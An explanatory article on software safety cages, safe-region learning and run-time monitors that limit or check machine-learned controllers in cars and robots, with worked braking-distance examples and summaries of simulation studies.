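# Software safety cages and safe-region learning for machine-learned controllers

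## Why limits are put around a learned controller

A software safety cage is a small program that checks the commands a machine-learned controller sends to a machine and limits or replaces any that look dangerous. Safe-region learning is a family of methods for finding out by experiment which states or settings are safe for a controller. These methods start from a few that engineers already know to be safe and add new ones only when the data so far make them very likely to be safe too. Both ideas belong to control engineering, and most work on them concerns vehicles and robots, where a learned controller often performs well but nobody can show that it always will.

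### The control loop

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on the subject, write the loop in its usual form. There is a system, which has a state x, the list of numbers that describes its present condition. A sensor turns the state into a measurement y. The controller (also called a policy, π) turns the measurement into an action u, and the action moves the system to its next state:

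x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), y(k) = h(x(k), n(k)), u(k) = π(y(k))

Here k counts time steps, f models the physics, h models the sensor, w is an outside disturbance such as a gust of wind, and n is measurement noise. The safety constraint g(x, u) ≤ 0 must hold at every step.

In a simple example, a car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stopped obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Its state consists of the gap d to the obstacle, in metres, which a radar measures, and the speed v. The action is an acceleration, never lower than −5 m/s², which the controller chooses every tenth of a second. The constraint is that d must not fall below zero. At full braking, the car takes 20/5 = 4 seconds to stop and covers v²/(2 × 5) = 400/10 = 40 metres. Because the physics is simple, one can work out the right answer by hand and check any controller, cage or learning method against it.

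### Two ways of learning a controller

An engineer could write π for this car in a few lines. In a learned controller, π instead has many adjustable numbers, usually the weights of a neural network, and training sets their values.

Imitation learning fits the function to recordings of an expert, who may be a person or another program. Each record pairs a situation with what the expert did in it, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the expert's. Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues built a controller of this kind for a task close to the running example in *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*. They recorded two hours of simulated motorway driving, in which the simulator's built-in rule-based driver followed two seconds behind another car. Their network takes in four numbers (the time gap to the car ahead, the relative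 speed, and its own car's speed and acceleration) and returns a pedal position between −1 for the brake and 1 for the gas. It has three layers of 50 neurons, or about 5,400 weights, which is tiny by present standards.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The engineer writes down a reward r for each step, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total,

E[ r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + … ],

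where γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the car, r might pay for progress and charge heavily for a collision. The search goes by trial and error, and the errors are real ones: some algorithms pick a random action every so often on purpose, since a policy that never departs from its habits never finds better ones. The tutorial calls the model-free methods, which build no model of the physics, extremely data-hungry, and adds that they come without any safety guarantee. (A penalty for crashing makes crashes rarer. It doesn't rule them out.)

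However a network is trained, its training covers only some situations, and it must extrapolate to the rest. Kuutti and colleagues trained a second, much smaller network, with a single layer of ten neurons, on the same recordings. In those recordings, the car ahead never accelerated or braked at more than 2 m/s², but in the tests it occasionally braked at 3 to 6 m/s². The small network coped with ordinary traffic, even on simulated wet roads, which its training data didn't include. When the car ahead braked hard, the network correctly began to slow down, but then accelerated until it crashed. It crashed six times in ten simulated hours, and, worryingly, its ordinary driving gave no warning of this. The researchers had deliberately made this network weak, so the result doesn't show how often a good one would fail.

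### Testing and proof

The larger network drove for ten hours without a collision, but this is limited evidence of safety. The car ahead made an emergency stop about once an hour, so the network faced roughly ten of them. If its true chance of crashing in each one were one in four, it would still avoid a collision in all ten about 6 percent of the time (0.75 to the tenth power).

More hours help, but dangerous situations are mostly rare. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, yet its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) still calls it impossible to find every edge case on the road. Its example is a car that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. To cover more of these cases, the company uses simulation in which the surrounding traffic reacts to its car. This greatly improves coverage, but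 the results are only as reliable as the simulator.

Reviewers of conventional software read the code, and testers make sure that every part of it has run at least once. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a review of the problem for the car industry, concluded that neither practice carries over to deep neural networks. A network's code is little more than a loop of multiplications and additions, and a single input will run nearly all of it. Reading the code tells a reviewer almost nothing, since the behaviour depends on the weights, and a large network could have hundreds of millions of those even in 2018.

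The remaining option is mathematical proof. A network verifier takes a range of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries either to prove that every input in the range meets the condition or to find one that doesn't. This is difficult because the most common kind of neuron has two modes. It passes its input on if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero, and the network computes a different linear function for each combination of modes. The 150 neurons of the motorway controller allow up to 2^150 combinations, about 10^45. Verifiers avoid listing them all by computing rough bounds on the output over the whole range. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the condition holds, they split the range or fix one neuron's mode, and try again on the pieces. This process can take a fraction of a second or fail to finish.

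Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe network verification as an open problem. The tools are improving and have become easier to build. Two researchers using the AI coding tool Claude Code produced the runner-up among thirteen in two months. The competition's networks range from a few hundred weights to 138 million, in an image classifier, and those for aircraft collision avoidance have 13,000. The largest figure somewhat overstates what the tools can handle. For vision transformers, a more modern design, the people who set the problem cut the networks down to two or three layers and under 80,000 weights because full-sized ones are so hard to verify, and the smaller networks label only about 60 percent of their test images correctly. The tools then try to prove that the label stays the same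 when no pixel value changes by more than 1/255. Yet nobody knows how to write a requirement such as "the car will not hit a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) names this limited range of expressible properties as a current challenge, along with scale.

A controller is even harder to verify, because proving something about one decision doesn't prove it for a whole drive. The verifier has to model the network and the physics together over many steps, and its approximate bounds tend to get looser with each step. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows theoretically that, even for networks only four neurons wide, relaxing the limit on the number of steps takes verification from problems a computer can solve quickly to undecidable ones, which no algorithm can solve in every case.

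In practice, some small neural controllers can be verified. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tests its verifier on twelve benchmark problems. The verifier proved an adaptive cruise control safe over 50 steps in half a second, where an older tool took 111 seconds. It certified six of the eight problems whose safety claims are true. Neither it nor the five other tools in the comparison could certify the remaining two, a quadrotor with twelve state variables and a docking spacecraft with four. Verification is now feasible for a small network that reads a gap and a speed, like one for the car in the running example, but not for a large network that turns camera images into steering.

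### A small program around a large one

An outer program can let engineers prove that a car will always have room to stop without analysing the network that drives it. For example, a few lines of code could read the gap and the speed, predict where the requested action would leave the car a tenth of a second later, and brake fully if that would leave less road than the car needs to stop. If the code allows the action, the car still has room to stop. If the code overrides it, the car had room a moment ago and is already braking as hard as it can, so it still has room. This reasoning doesn't depend on the network's size or training, so engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof.

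*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses the same separation in a slightly different way, with a theorem prover. It proves that a simple abstract controller keeps the car safe for an unlimited time, and derives from that proof a short list of conditions on the action. Verifying the neural network then requires showing that its outputs satisfy these conditions.

The car industry began using the term "safety cage" partly because of a certification problem. ISO 26262, a new safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, was about to appear when Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues (2011) warned in *Safe automotive software* that certifying driver-assistance systems built on complex algorithms could be "very complex or even impossible". They proposed an architecture with "adaptive software safety cages", which would allow formal verification and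 reduce the safety requirements on the control software itself. As Borg and colleagues describe the scheme, it divides operation into a valid area and an invalid one where hazards can arise. When the controlled function is about to enter the invalid area, the cage triggers a safe action, such as an emergency stop or a gradual reduction of what the system does. The complicated function could then go through ordinary quality control while the simple cage met the stricter demands.

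The abstract of the 2011 paper speaks of driver assistance and doesn't mention machine learning. But the argument needs only a function too complicated to certify, and neural networks soon supplied the extreme case. Kuutti and colleagues make it for them almost unchanged: engineers can interpret a cage's behaviour, so the traditional validation techniques apply to the cage even though they fail on the network. (Usage has stayed loose. The industry workshops that Borg and colleagues ran applied the word "cage" to a device that looks for unfamiliar inputs, which is closer to a run-time monitor, a program that watches a system and reports when a stated condition fails.)

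The proof for the car holds only if the radar measures the gap correctly and the brakes deliver 5 m/s², which they won't on ice. It also covers only forward collisions, so the cage does nothing to prevent a bad lane change. And the cage depends on something detecting the obstacle first, which in a real car is often a neural network.

The outer program does not always stay small, either. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies trajectories from the company's generative driving model. The 2026 post adds that this layer, which checks each plan against hard physical limits and traffic law, is itself AI-based. That may be hard to avoid, since a program has to interpret the scene to judge whether a path is dangerous or illegal. But the argument for the cage relied on its simplicity, and that argument is weaker for any learned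 part of the checker.

### Safe actions, safe states and safe settings

Engineers call three different kinds of thing "safe", and the literature doesn't always keep them apart.

Whether an action is safe depends on when it is taken. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 metres to stop, so if it is 41 metres from the obstacle and brakes fully, it stops with a metre to spare. If it first coasts for a tenth of a second, it uses up two metres and will hit the obstacle at about 3 m/s even if it then brakes fully. The same coasting would be harmless at 100 metres. Safety cages work on the individual action the controller has just requested.

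A state is safe if harm can still be avoided from it, so having avoided harm so far isn't enough. When the car is 30 metres from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, it has hit nothing and the constraint holds, but even with full braking it will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s. Schoellig and colleagues make the general point that meeting a constraint at one instant doesn't guarantee meeting it later. Two concepts address this problem. The recoverable region is the set of states from which a trusted fallback controller can still keep the system safe. An invariant set is a set of states that the system, once inside, never leaves under a given controller.

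A setting is a number inside the controller that stays fixed for a whole run. Suppose the car's controller starts to brake at a gap of b metres and then slows at a steady 4 m/s². From 20 m/s the car needs 400/8 = 50 metres to stop, so it stops five metres short if b = 55 and collides at about 6 m/s if b = 45. Judging b requires a complete run, or a prediction of one, rather than a single moment. Safe Bayesian optimisation searches for better settings while trying only those that it predicts will, with high probability, respect a safety limit. It typically handles a few numbers, perhaps a few tens, not the thousands or millions of weights in a network.

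A safety judgement at one level doesn't settle the others. The setting b = 45 is unsafe, although the car is in a safe state when it starts to brake. With a cage around the controller, the same setting would do no damage, because at about 14 m/s, with 20 metres left, the gentle braking would no longer be enough and the cage would order full braking. The setting b = 55 is safe from 20 m/s but not from 25 m/s, where the same steady braking takes 78 metres.

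## Output limits written as rules

A safety cage can be as short as one line of code. The simplest kind is a clamp, a fixed lower and upper limit on a command. When the learned controller asks for an action u, the machine receives

u′ = min(max(u, u_min), u_max)

so a request inside the limits passes unchanged and a request outside them becomes the nearest limit. Clamps aren't specific to learned controllers: the F-16 fighter's flight computer, for example, caps the load factor (lift as a multiple of weight) that a pilot can command.

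### Clamps and rate limits

Suppose a clamp keeps the acceleration of the car in the running example between −3.5 and 2 m/s². However badly the network extrapolates, it can't make the car accelerate at 6 m/s², and an engineer can confirm this by reading the clamp's line of code. But the limits don't depend on how far away the obstacle is. The clamp allows a request to accelerate at 2 m/s² when the obstacle is 41 metres away, and it allows the request to coast even though coasting uses up the last two metres of stopping room.

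The lower limit can cause a crash. At 3.5 m/s² the car needs 400/7 = 57 metres to stop, not 40, so if it starts braking 50 metres from the obstacle, it will hit the obstacle at 7 m/s. A tight limit on braking prevents needless emergency stops, which could get the car hit from behind, but no fixed limit can do this and still allow the necessary ones.

A rate limit restricts how much the command can change from one step to the next:

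|u′(k) − u′(k−1)| ≤ r

With r = 0.5 m/s² per tenth of a second, a glitch that commands full braking for a single step slows the car by 0.05 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. The limit protects against sudden jerks and flickering outputs, but not against a mistake that lasts, because the command can still reach any value within a second or so. It also delays correct responses. When the brakes have to build up over ten steps, the car needs about 49 metres instead of 40 to stop from 20 m/s. An engineer can avoid this delay by letting the brakes come on at once and limiting only how fast they come off. This doesn't work for steering, because a sudden change in either direction can be dangerous.

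Commercial driver assistance uses limits of this kind around neural networks. openpilot, an open-source system from comma.ai, steers an ordinary car and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. Its documentation page *Safety* requires that the car never change its path too quickly for the driver to react, and takes its limits from two industry standards, ISO 11270 and ISO 15622. Under these limits, the strongest permitted steering command takes 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so under that command it would already be over the line if the driver took a full second to respond.

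A post on the company's blog, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, claims that none of the system's functional safety depends on the neural network, and invites users to modify the network as long as they leave the limits and driver monitoring unchanged. The post explicitly assumes that with an attentive driver, "doing nothing is always a safe option". The limits can stop the car from jerking the wheel but can't make it brake for an obstacle that the network has missed, and the post warns drivers never to rely on the car to take an action. Without a driver, a safety cage must also be able to trigger actions such as braking, as well as block unsafe ones.

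### A limit that follows the traffic

A situation-dependent limit recalculates the permitted range at each step from what the sensors report. The motorway cage that Kuutti and colleagues tested in 2019 works this way, and Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, write out its formulas. It watches two quantities. If d is the gap in metres, v the speed of the caged car and v_lead the speed of the car ahead, then

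time headway h = d / v

time to collision c = d / (v − v_lead)

Headway is how long the caged car would take to cover the present gap. Time to collision is how long until the cars touch if both hold their speeds. Each quantity determines a minimum braking value, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for full braking:

| Time headway h | Braking required | Time to collision c | Braking required |
|---|---|---|---|
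| above 1.6 s | 0 | above 2.5 s | 0 |
| 1.0 to 1.6 s | 1 − 0.5h | 1.5 to 2.5 s | 1.25 − 0.5c |
| 0.5 to 1.0 s | 1.5 − h | 1.0 to 1.5 s | 2 − c |
| 0.5 s or less | 1 | 1.0 s or less | 1 |

The car then receives the largest of three values, the two in the table and the network's own:

b = max(b_headway, b_collision, b_network)

Suppose the caged car is travelling at 30 m/s and the car ahead at 24 m/s. At a gap of 36 metres, the headway is 36/30 = 1.2 seconds, so the headway rule requires 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 of full braking. The time to collision is 36/6 = 6 seconds, so the time-to-collision rule requires none. If the network outputs acceleration or no braking, the car brakes at 0.4. If the network outputs braking of 0.6, the cage leaves it unchanged. At a gap of 12 metres, the headway is 0.4 seconds and the time to collision is 2 seconds. The headway rule requires full braking and the time-to-collision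 rule only 0.25, so the car brakes fully.

The braking required by the headway rule jumps at a headway of 1.6 seconds, which is a gap of 48 metres at 30 m/s. Just beyond 48 metres the rule requires no braking, but at 48 metres it requires 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, a fifth of full braking. Neither rule has any other jumps. The network's target headway is 2 seconds, only 12 metres further back at this speed. A network that tended to creep forward could hover around the threshold, with the brakes going on and off. A rate limit would smooth the braking but slow the response.

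When the car ahead is pulling away, v − v_lead is negative, so c is negative too. A program that followed the table literally would treat this as "1.0 s or less" and brake fully. It has to treat the time to collision as infinite whenever the gap is steady or growing.

### Why the cage needs both measures

If two cars are both travelling at 30 m/s, 12 metres apart, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite and the collision rule requires nothing. The headway of 0.4 seconds does show the danger, which is that the car behind would have almost no time to respond if the car in front braked hard.

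The opposite case is a car approaching something much slower. At 30 m/s with a stationary queue 60 metres ahead, the headway and the time to collision are both 2 seconds. That headway is the network's target, and the headway rule requires nothing, but the collision rule requires 0.25.

Comparing the two columns of the table shows that the collision rule can require more than the headway rule only if the car ahead is going less than half as fast as the caged car. That condition holds when the caged car approaches a slow queue or a stopped vehicle, but not in ordinary motorway following.

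The running example meets it, and the rules fail to prevent a collision. Suppose full braking is 5 m/s², deceleration is proportional to the braking value, and the network outputs no braking as the car approaches the stopped obstacle at 20 m/s. The collision rule takes effect at 50 metres, when the car still has 10 metres more than it needs to stop. But the braking it requires starts at zero and increases too slowly. By the time the rule requires full braking, the car is 16 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 16 m/s, and needs 25 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle at almost 10 m/s. The stopping-distance rule from the previous section would not override the network until about 42 metres, but would then brake fully and stop the car in time.

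With brakes twice as strong, the collision rule would prevent this crash too. Kuutti and colleagues adjusted their thresholds to avoid collisions with a moving car ahead with few unnecessary interventions, so this example falls outside the rules' intended use. It still shows that the formulas contain no term for grip, which matters on any road. On a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.5, within the simulated range, tyres can deliver only about 5 m/s² of deceleration, yet the cage requires the same pedal value at the same headway as on a dry road.

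### What the simulation found

The 2019 experiment ran two networks with the cage on for ten simulated hours each, in five-minute episodes. At the start of each episode, the simulator picked a road friction between 0.4 and 1.0. The car ahead varied its speed between 17 and 40 m/s during the episode.

The larger, "deep" network needed no interventions because its headway never fell below 1.74 seconds, which is above the 1.6-second threshold. This is evidence that the cage leaves a competent controller alone, one of the design goals, but it doesn't show that the cage can protect anyone. The simulator's rule-based driver, whose recordings had trained both networks, kept a longer headway on average but at one point let it drop to 1.05 seconds, where the cage would have required nearly half of full braking.

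The evidence of protection comes from the deliberately weak "shallow" network, which crashed six times in ten hours without the cage. With the cage it had no collisions, and the cage changed 360 control actions, which lasted 14.4 seconds in total, or 0.04 percent of the driving time. In two emergencies that Kuutti and colleagues show in detail, one on a fairly dry road and one on a slippery one, the cage slowed the car until the headway was safe again and then handed control back. The closest approach was 7.25 metres. (The researchers also used the interventions to retrain the network, which later needed fewer of them.)

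The uncaged run had six crashes and the caged run had none, a large difference for about ten emergency stops in each, and it is clear how the cage made that difference. But the test was about the easiest that such a cage could face. During the caged run, the car ahead never went slower than 17 m/s and the closing speed never exceeded 13.5 m/s. The caged car was therefore never closing at more than 13.5/30.5, or 44 percent, of its own speed, and below 50 percent the collision rule can't require more than the headway rule. The headway rule alone would therefore have produced all 360 changes, and the collision rule, which is meant for stopped traffic, had no effect on the result.

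The simulated motorway also had only one lane and two vehicles, so no car could cut in. Suppose a car doing 24 m/s moves in 12 metres ahead of one doing 30 m/s, then brakes as hard as it can. If both cars can brake at 5 m/s², the one in front needs 57.6 metres to stop and the one behind needs 90, or 32.4 metres more. The gap is only 12 metres, so they collide even if the cage applies full braking at once. The collision isn't caused by an error in the network's output, and a limit on that output could have prevented it only by keeping the car slower beforehand.

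Forward collision was also the only hazard considered. Because the final command is the largest of three values, the cage can add braking but never remove it, and the network can't overrule a false alarm. If a radar mistook a metal bridge for a stopped lorry, the car would brake hard regardless of the traffic behind it. The simulation had no following vehicle, so it didn't test the risk of a rear-end collision.

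Measurement errors that overstate the gap would disable the cage without warning. If the sensor reads the gap 20 percent too long, a true headway of 1.4 seconds is measured as 1.68 seconds, and the cage requires no braking when it should require 0.3 of full braking. Kuutti and colleagues list faulty measurements, steering and urban driving as future work.

### Forbidden combinations

A safety cage can limit outputs with a rule that forbids certain behaviour in certain situations, instead of calculating a number. Adler, Feth and Schneider proposed five cages of this type in *Safety engineering for autonomous vehicles* (2016). One of their constraints, which Kuutti and colleagues quote, forbids "accelerating if a slower vehicle is closely in front". The five cages correspond to the safety integrity levels of ISO 26262, which grades hazards by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation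 comes up and how well a driver could control it. The standard requires more rigorous development at stricter levels.

The cages belonged to a device that Adler and colleagues called a safety supervisor. Borg and colleagues describe the supervisor as part of a wider safety approach with a structured four-step method for finding the most critical combinations of behaviour and situation. A real car needs some systematic way like this to decide which hazards should have rules. Kuutti and colleagues did not address that problem with their motorway cage, since they began with one hazard and built a good rule for it.

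Forbidden combinations are easy to read and to connect to a hazard analysis, but words such as "closely" must be defined numerically before a computer can apply them. A ban can also be too weak, because a car that coasts into a stopped obstacle isn't accelerating and so obeys the quoted constraint. To prevent that collision, the rule has to require braking and specify how much.

### Limits on robots driven by large models

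Since 2025, researchers have been putting similar limits around much stronger controllers, including vision-language-action models. These large neural networks take camera images and a plain-language instruction and output robot movements. They can interpret an instruction such as "stop at the TV monitor", but nothing guarantees that the path they choose is clear.

Checks on the wording of a plan don't solve this. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey published in 2025, gives the example of a robot told to wipe a surface. Wiping is a permitted action, so a check on the plan lets it through. The arm then follows its path into a cup, and the force of contact shoots up. A cap on force catches the error where it happens, whatever caused it further up. (A clamp on speed might not, since a slow arm can press hard.)

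*PaCo-VLA* (2026) describes situation-dependent limits for tasks that involve contact. A governor monitors the measured forces and torques, and when they go out of bounds it reduces the robot's speed and orders a recovery or a safety stop before the task can move to its next stage. The design also handles the case where the large model delivers no usable command, which a clamp can't do. If the model's proposal is missing or out of date, the robot becomes less stiff and more heavily damped and stays at the same stage until valid information returns.

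*Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of a cage around general-purpose models. Versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, along with NaVILA, a model made for navigation, directed a humanoid robot around rooms with obstacles. The models could request only turns of up to 45 degrees and forward moves of up to 75 centimetres, which is already a clamp. A planner then converted each request into motion, using a map the robot built from its laser scanner.

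The safety rule in the planner limits how quickly the robot can reduce its clearance, the distance from each part of its body to the nearest mapped obstacle. In each planned step of 0.05 seconds, every part must keep at least 95 percent of the clearance it had. A part one metre from a table can therefore move at most five centimetres closer in a step, a speed of 1 m/s. At 20 centimetres, the limit is 0.2 m/s. In the motorway cage's terms, this is a minimum time to collision of one second. If no candidate path obeys the rule, the robot stands still.

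Standing still always satisfies the rule, because the mathematical model assumes that the robot reaches any commanded speed at once, including zero. The same one-second limit would let the car in the running example come within 20 metres of the obstacle at 20 m/s, although it needs 40 metres to stop. Assuming instant speed changes is more reasonable for a robot at walking pace, but a real humanoid doesn't stop instantly either, and the proof leaves out delays and errors in following commands.

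In a room 12 metres square, each of the four models received 15 instructions, once with the cage and once without. All 60 uncaged runs ended in a collision, and none of the 60 caged runs did. However, switching off the cage also switched off the local planner and the route planner, which left the robot with no obstacle avoidance. The comparison shows that these models can't safely navigate a cluttered room by themselves, but not how much of the improvement is due to the rule.

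Smaller experiments isolate the rule's effect by running the planner with and without it. The planner already had a penalty for getting close to obstacles, which it could trade against progress towards the goal. With a fixed obstacle in the way, the robot collided in 16 of 20 runs with the penalty alone and in none of 20 with the rule added. When an obstacle suddenly appeared after the robot had started to move, it collided in all 20 runs without the rule and in none of 20 with it, although it could replan its whole route in both conditions. In longer tasks, with 75 runs in each condition, the rule reduced the collision rate to zero, from 33 percent on simple tasks and 50 percent on complex ones. The robot completed 75 percent of these tasks with or without the rule.

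Avoiding collisions can keep a robot from completing its task. In the fixed-obstacle experiment, Claude reached the target object in four of five runs without the rule, but hit something on the way in some of them. With the rule, it hit nothing and never reached the object. Five runs are too few to say much about Claude, and across all four models the share of runs that reached the object rose slightly with the rule, from 35 to 40 percent. *VLSA*, which describes a safety layer that changes only the unsafe actions of a vision-language-action model, reports better task completion as well as fewer collisions, presumably because a robot that has hit something often can't finish.

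The same rule did less well on a four-legged robot with an older laser scanner. Collisions fell from 67 to 20 percent on simple tasks and from 91 to 8 percent on complex ones. Kulkarni and colleagues trace most of the remaining collisions to thin wires, table edges, narrow poles and objects in the scanner's blind spots. None of these were in the robot's map, so the rule treated the space they occupied as free.

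## Run-time monitors and what they can detect

The four-legged robot's safety rule worked as designed on an incomplete map, and any cage that receives wrong information can fail in the same way. Engineers therefore add run-time monitors to check the sensors, the networks that interpret them or the behaviour of the whole machine. (What the machine should do after an alarm is a separate problem.)

### Errors that nothing measures

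A speed limit is easy to monitor because the car can measure its speed, compare it with the limit and raise an alarm if the speed is higher. A monitor can't use the same kind of comparison to detect that the camera network has missed a pedestrian. It would need a correct list of the people on the road, which would make the network unnecessary.

A run-time monitor can't directly observe when a perception network misses an object, reports one that isn't there, or gets an object's class or size wrong. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) treats this as a central difference between monitoring perception and monitoring ordinary software. The monitor has to rely on indirect signs, such as disagreement between two sensors, physically impossible motion, a detection that vanishes from one image to the next, or activity inside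 the network unlike any that occurred in training.

Some run-time monitors check a neural network's inputs, internal activity or outputs, while others check the state of the whole system, such as a car's position and speed.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Much of the research on monitoring perception focuses on detecting inputs unlike the training data, on the theory that a network is least reliable on them. One method uses an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Engineers train it only on ordinary scenes, so it rebuilds an image from a muddy lens badly. At run time, the monitor raises an alarm if the rebuilt image differs from the original by more than a set threshold. Because the method examines only the image, it can't determine whether the driving network would have handled that image correctly.

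A monitor can also check the network's internal activity, which is closer to its decision than the input is. To build a box monitor, engineers choose one layer, run the training data through the network, record the lowest and highest value that each neuron produces, and widen each range slightly. Together, these ranges form the box. At run time, the monitor raises an alarm if any neuron's value leaves its range. The box also makes verification easier, because a verifier can ignore the pixels and prove a property of the later layers for all values inside the box. The proof applies whenever the monitor raises no alarm.

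A box ignores how neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons have a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together, and a new image puts one of them two standard deviations above its average and the other two below. Each value is ordinary by itself, so the box accepts the image. The Mahalanobis distance, which takes the correlation into account, is

√[(2² + 2² + 2 × 0.9 × 2 × 2) / (1 − 0.9²)] = √(15.2 / 0.19) = 8.9

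If both neurons had been two standard deviations above average, the distance would have been only 2.1. A monitor with a threshold of 3 would accept this common combination and flag the unusual one.

The simplest output monitor uses the network's own confidence. An image classifier gives each class i a raw score s_i, and a final step called the softmax turns the scores into numbers that add up to one:

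p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

T is normally 1. Cheng and colleagues show why these probabilities are unreliable. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothes. It assigned about 4,000 of them to a digit with a probability of at least 0.95.

Raising T, or temperature scaling, can help. Suppose an image of a digit scores 12 for one class and 0 for the other nine, while an image of a shoe scores 6 for one class and 0 for the others. With T = 1, the top probabilities are 99.99 and 98 percent, so both look certain. With T = 3, they fall to 86 and 45 percent, and a threshold of 60 percent separates them. In Cheng and colleagues' test, T = 3 and this threshold filtered out many of the clothing images while maintaining performance on digits. They warn that one set of clothing images is not a principled sample of all unfamiliar inputs.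 For example, a threshold that rejects shoes may still accept a pedestrian in an unusual costume.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss many errors, since networks also make mistakes on images much like those they trained on. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys monitors that work alongside a network without changing it, and concludes that no single one covers all the risks. Its table of leading methods has 16 entries, published between 2019 and 2024. Six were tested at least partly on handwritten digits, and only one is listed as detecting missed objects. That monitor uses the activity in several layers of a lidar-based detector (lidar measures distance with laser light). In its developers' tests on recorded driving data, earlier layers revealed errors better than the last one. The survey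 gives no detection rates, so it can't show which method works best, or whether any works well enough for a car.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, in which a parked ambulance partly blocked the view. At night in the rain, the system's confidence in what it had detected rose and then fell again, and detection came too late for safe driving. The tests did not include a monitor. One that compared successive images might detect the drop in confidence, but it would have nothing to compare before the first detection, when the car was losing the most time.

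### Bounding the true state despite noise

Monitoring the whole system is easier in one respect, because physics limits how fast a car's state can change. An interval observer uses those limits to compute lower and upper bounds on each part of the state at every time step. *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (Xiang, 2021) presents one for systems that contain a neural network. *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) also accounts for disturbances and measurement noise.

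Lan and colleagues' observer starts with bounds on the present state and computes the sensor readings consistent with them. It then finds the lowest and highest commands that the network could give for any of those readings. Xiang's method finds these limits layer by layer. For example, if a neuron computes 2x − 3y, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, the result is at least 2 − 3 = −1 and at most 4 − 0 = 4. This method is fast, but it ignores the connections between neurons, so the bounds become loose. Lan and colleagues instead get the tightest bounds by solving an optimisation problem, which took an average of 0.006 seconds per step for a network with 30 hidden neurons.

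Next, the observer applies the equations of motion to the bounds, assuming the worst disturbance in each direction. When a sensor reading is available, the observer also moves both bounds towards it, allowing for the largest possible noise.

In their simulated cruise control, no sensor measures acceleration, which lags behind the network's command. Every tenth of a second, the acceleration keeps roughly 80 percent of its old value and takes 20 percent of the commanded one. Suppose the observer starts with bounds of −1 and 1 m/s², and finds that the network's command must lie between −0.5 and −0.3 m/s². Ignoring friction, the new bounds are

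upper: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0.74

lower: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.90

If the range of commands stays the same, the bounds are only about 0.4 m/s² apart after one second.

If the whole interval lies inside the safe range, the state is safe. Otherwise, Lan and colleagues call its safety "undefined", because either the state is unsafe or the bounds are too loose. The bounds can also reveal faults. A small error of at most 0.3 in the command pushed it outside the tightest bounds but not the looser ones. When the researchers corrupted the other car's reported position by up to 5 metres, the network's command stayed within its bounds, but the measured gap went outside its own.

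These guarantees depend on the assumed limit on noise. The simulation set it at 0.001, which for a distance is one millimetre, far more precise than a car's radar. A larger limit would be more realistic but would loosen the bounds. A noise limit also covers only readings that are slightly wrong, not a sensor that returns nothing for a pedestrian.

Rules about behaviour over time need less mathematics. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes monitors for a simulated aircraft that follows a runway's centre line using a neural network that processes camera images. One rule raises an alarm if the aircraft's heading is more than 10 degrees off and doesn't return to within 8 degrees in about ten seconds. The wait filters out brief errors that the steering will correct anyway. Ten seconds is reasonable for a slowly taxiing aircraft,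 but a car at 20 m/s would travel 200 metres in that time.

### Allowing for perception error

A cage can also allow for perception error in advance by widening its safety envelope, the space that must stay clear around the car. In the running example, the car must brake when the gap falls to about 42 metres. Suppose the radar's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres. If the car brakes at a measured 42 metres, the true gap has a 50 percent chance of already being too short. Reducing this chance to one in 1,000 takes a margin of 3.1 standard deviations, or 6.2 metres, so the car must brake at a measured 48.2 metres. Reducing it to one in a million takes a margin of 9.5 metres. Errors in speed matter too, since a car actually travelling at 21 m/s needs 44.1 metres to stop.

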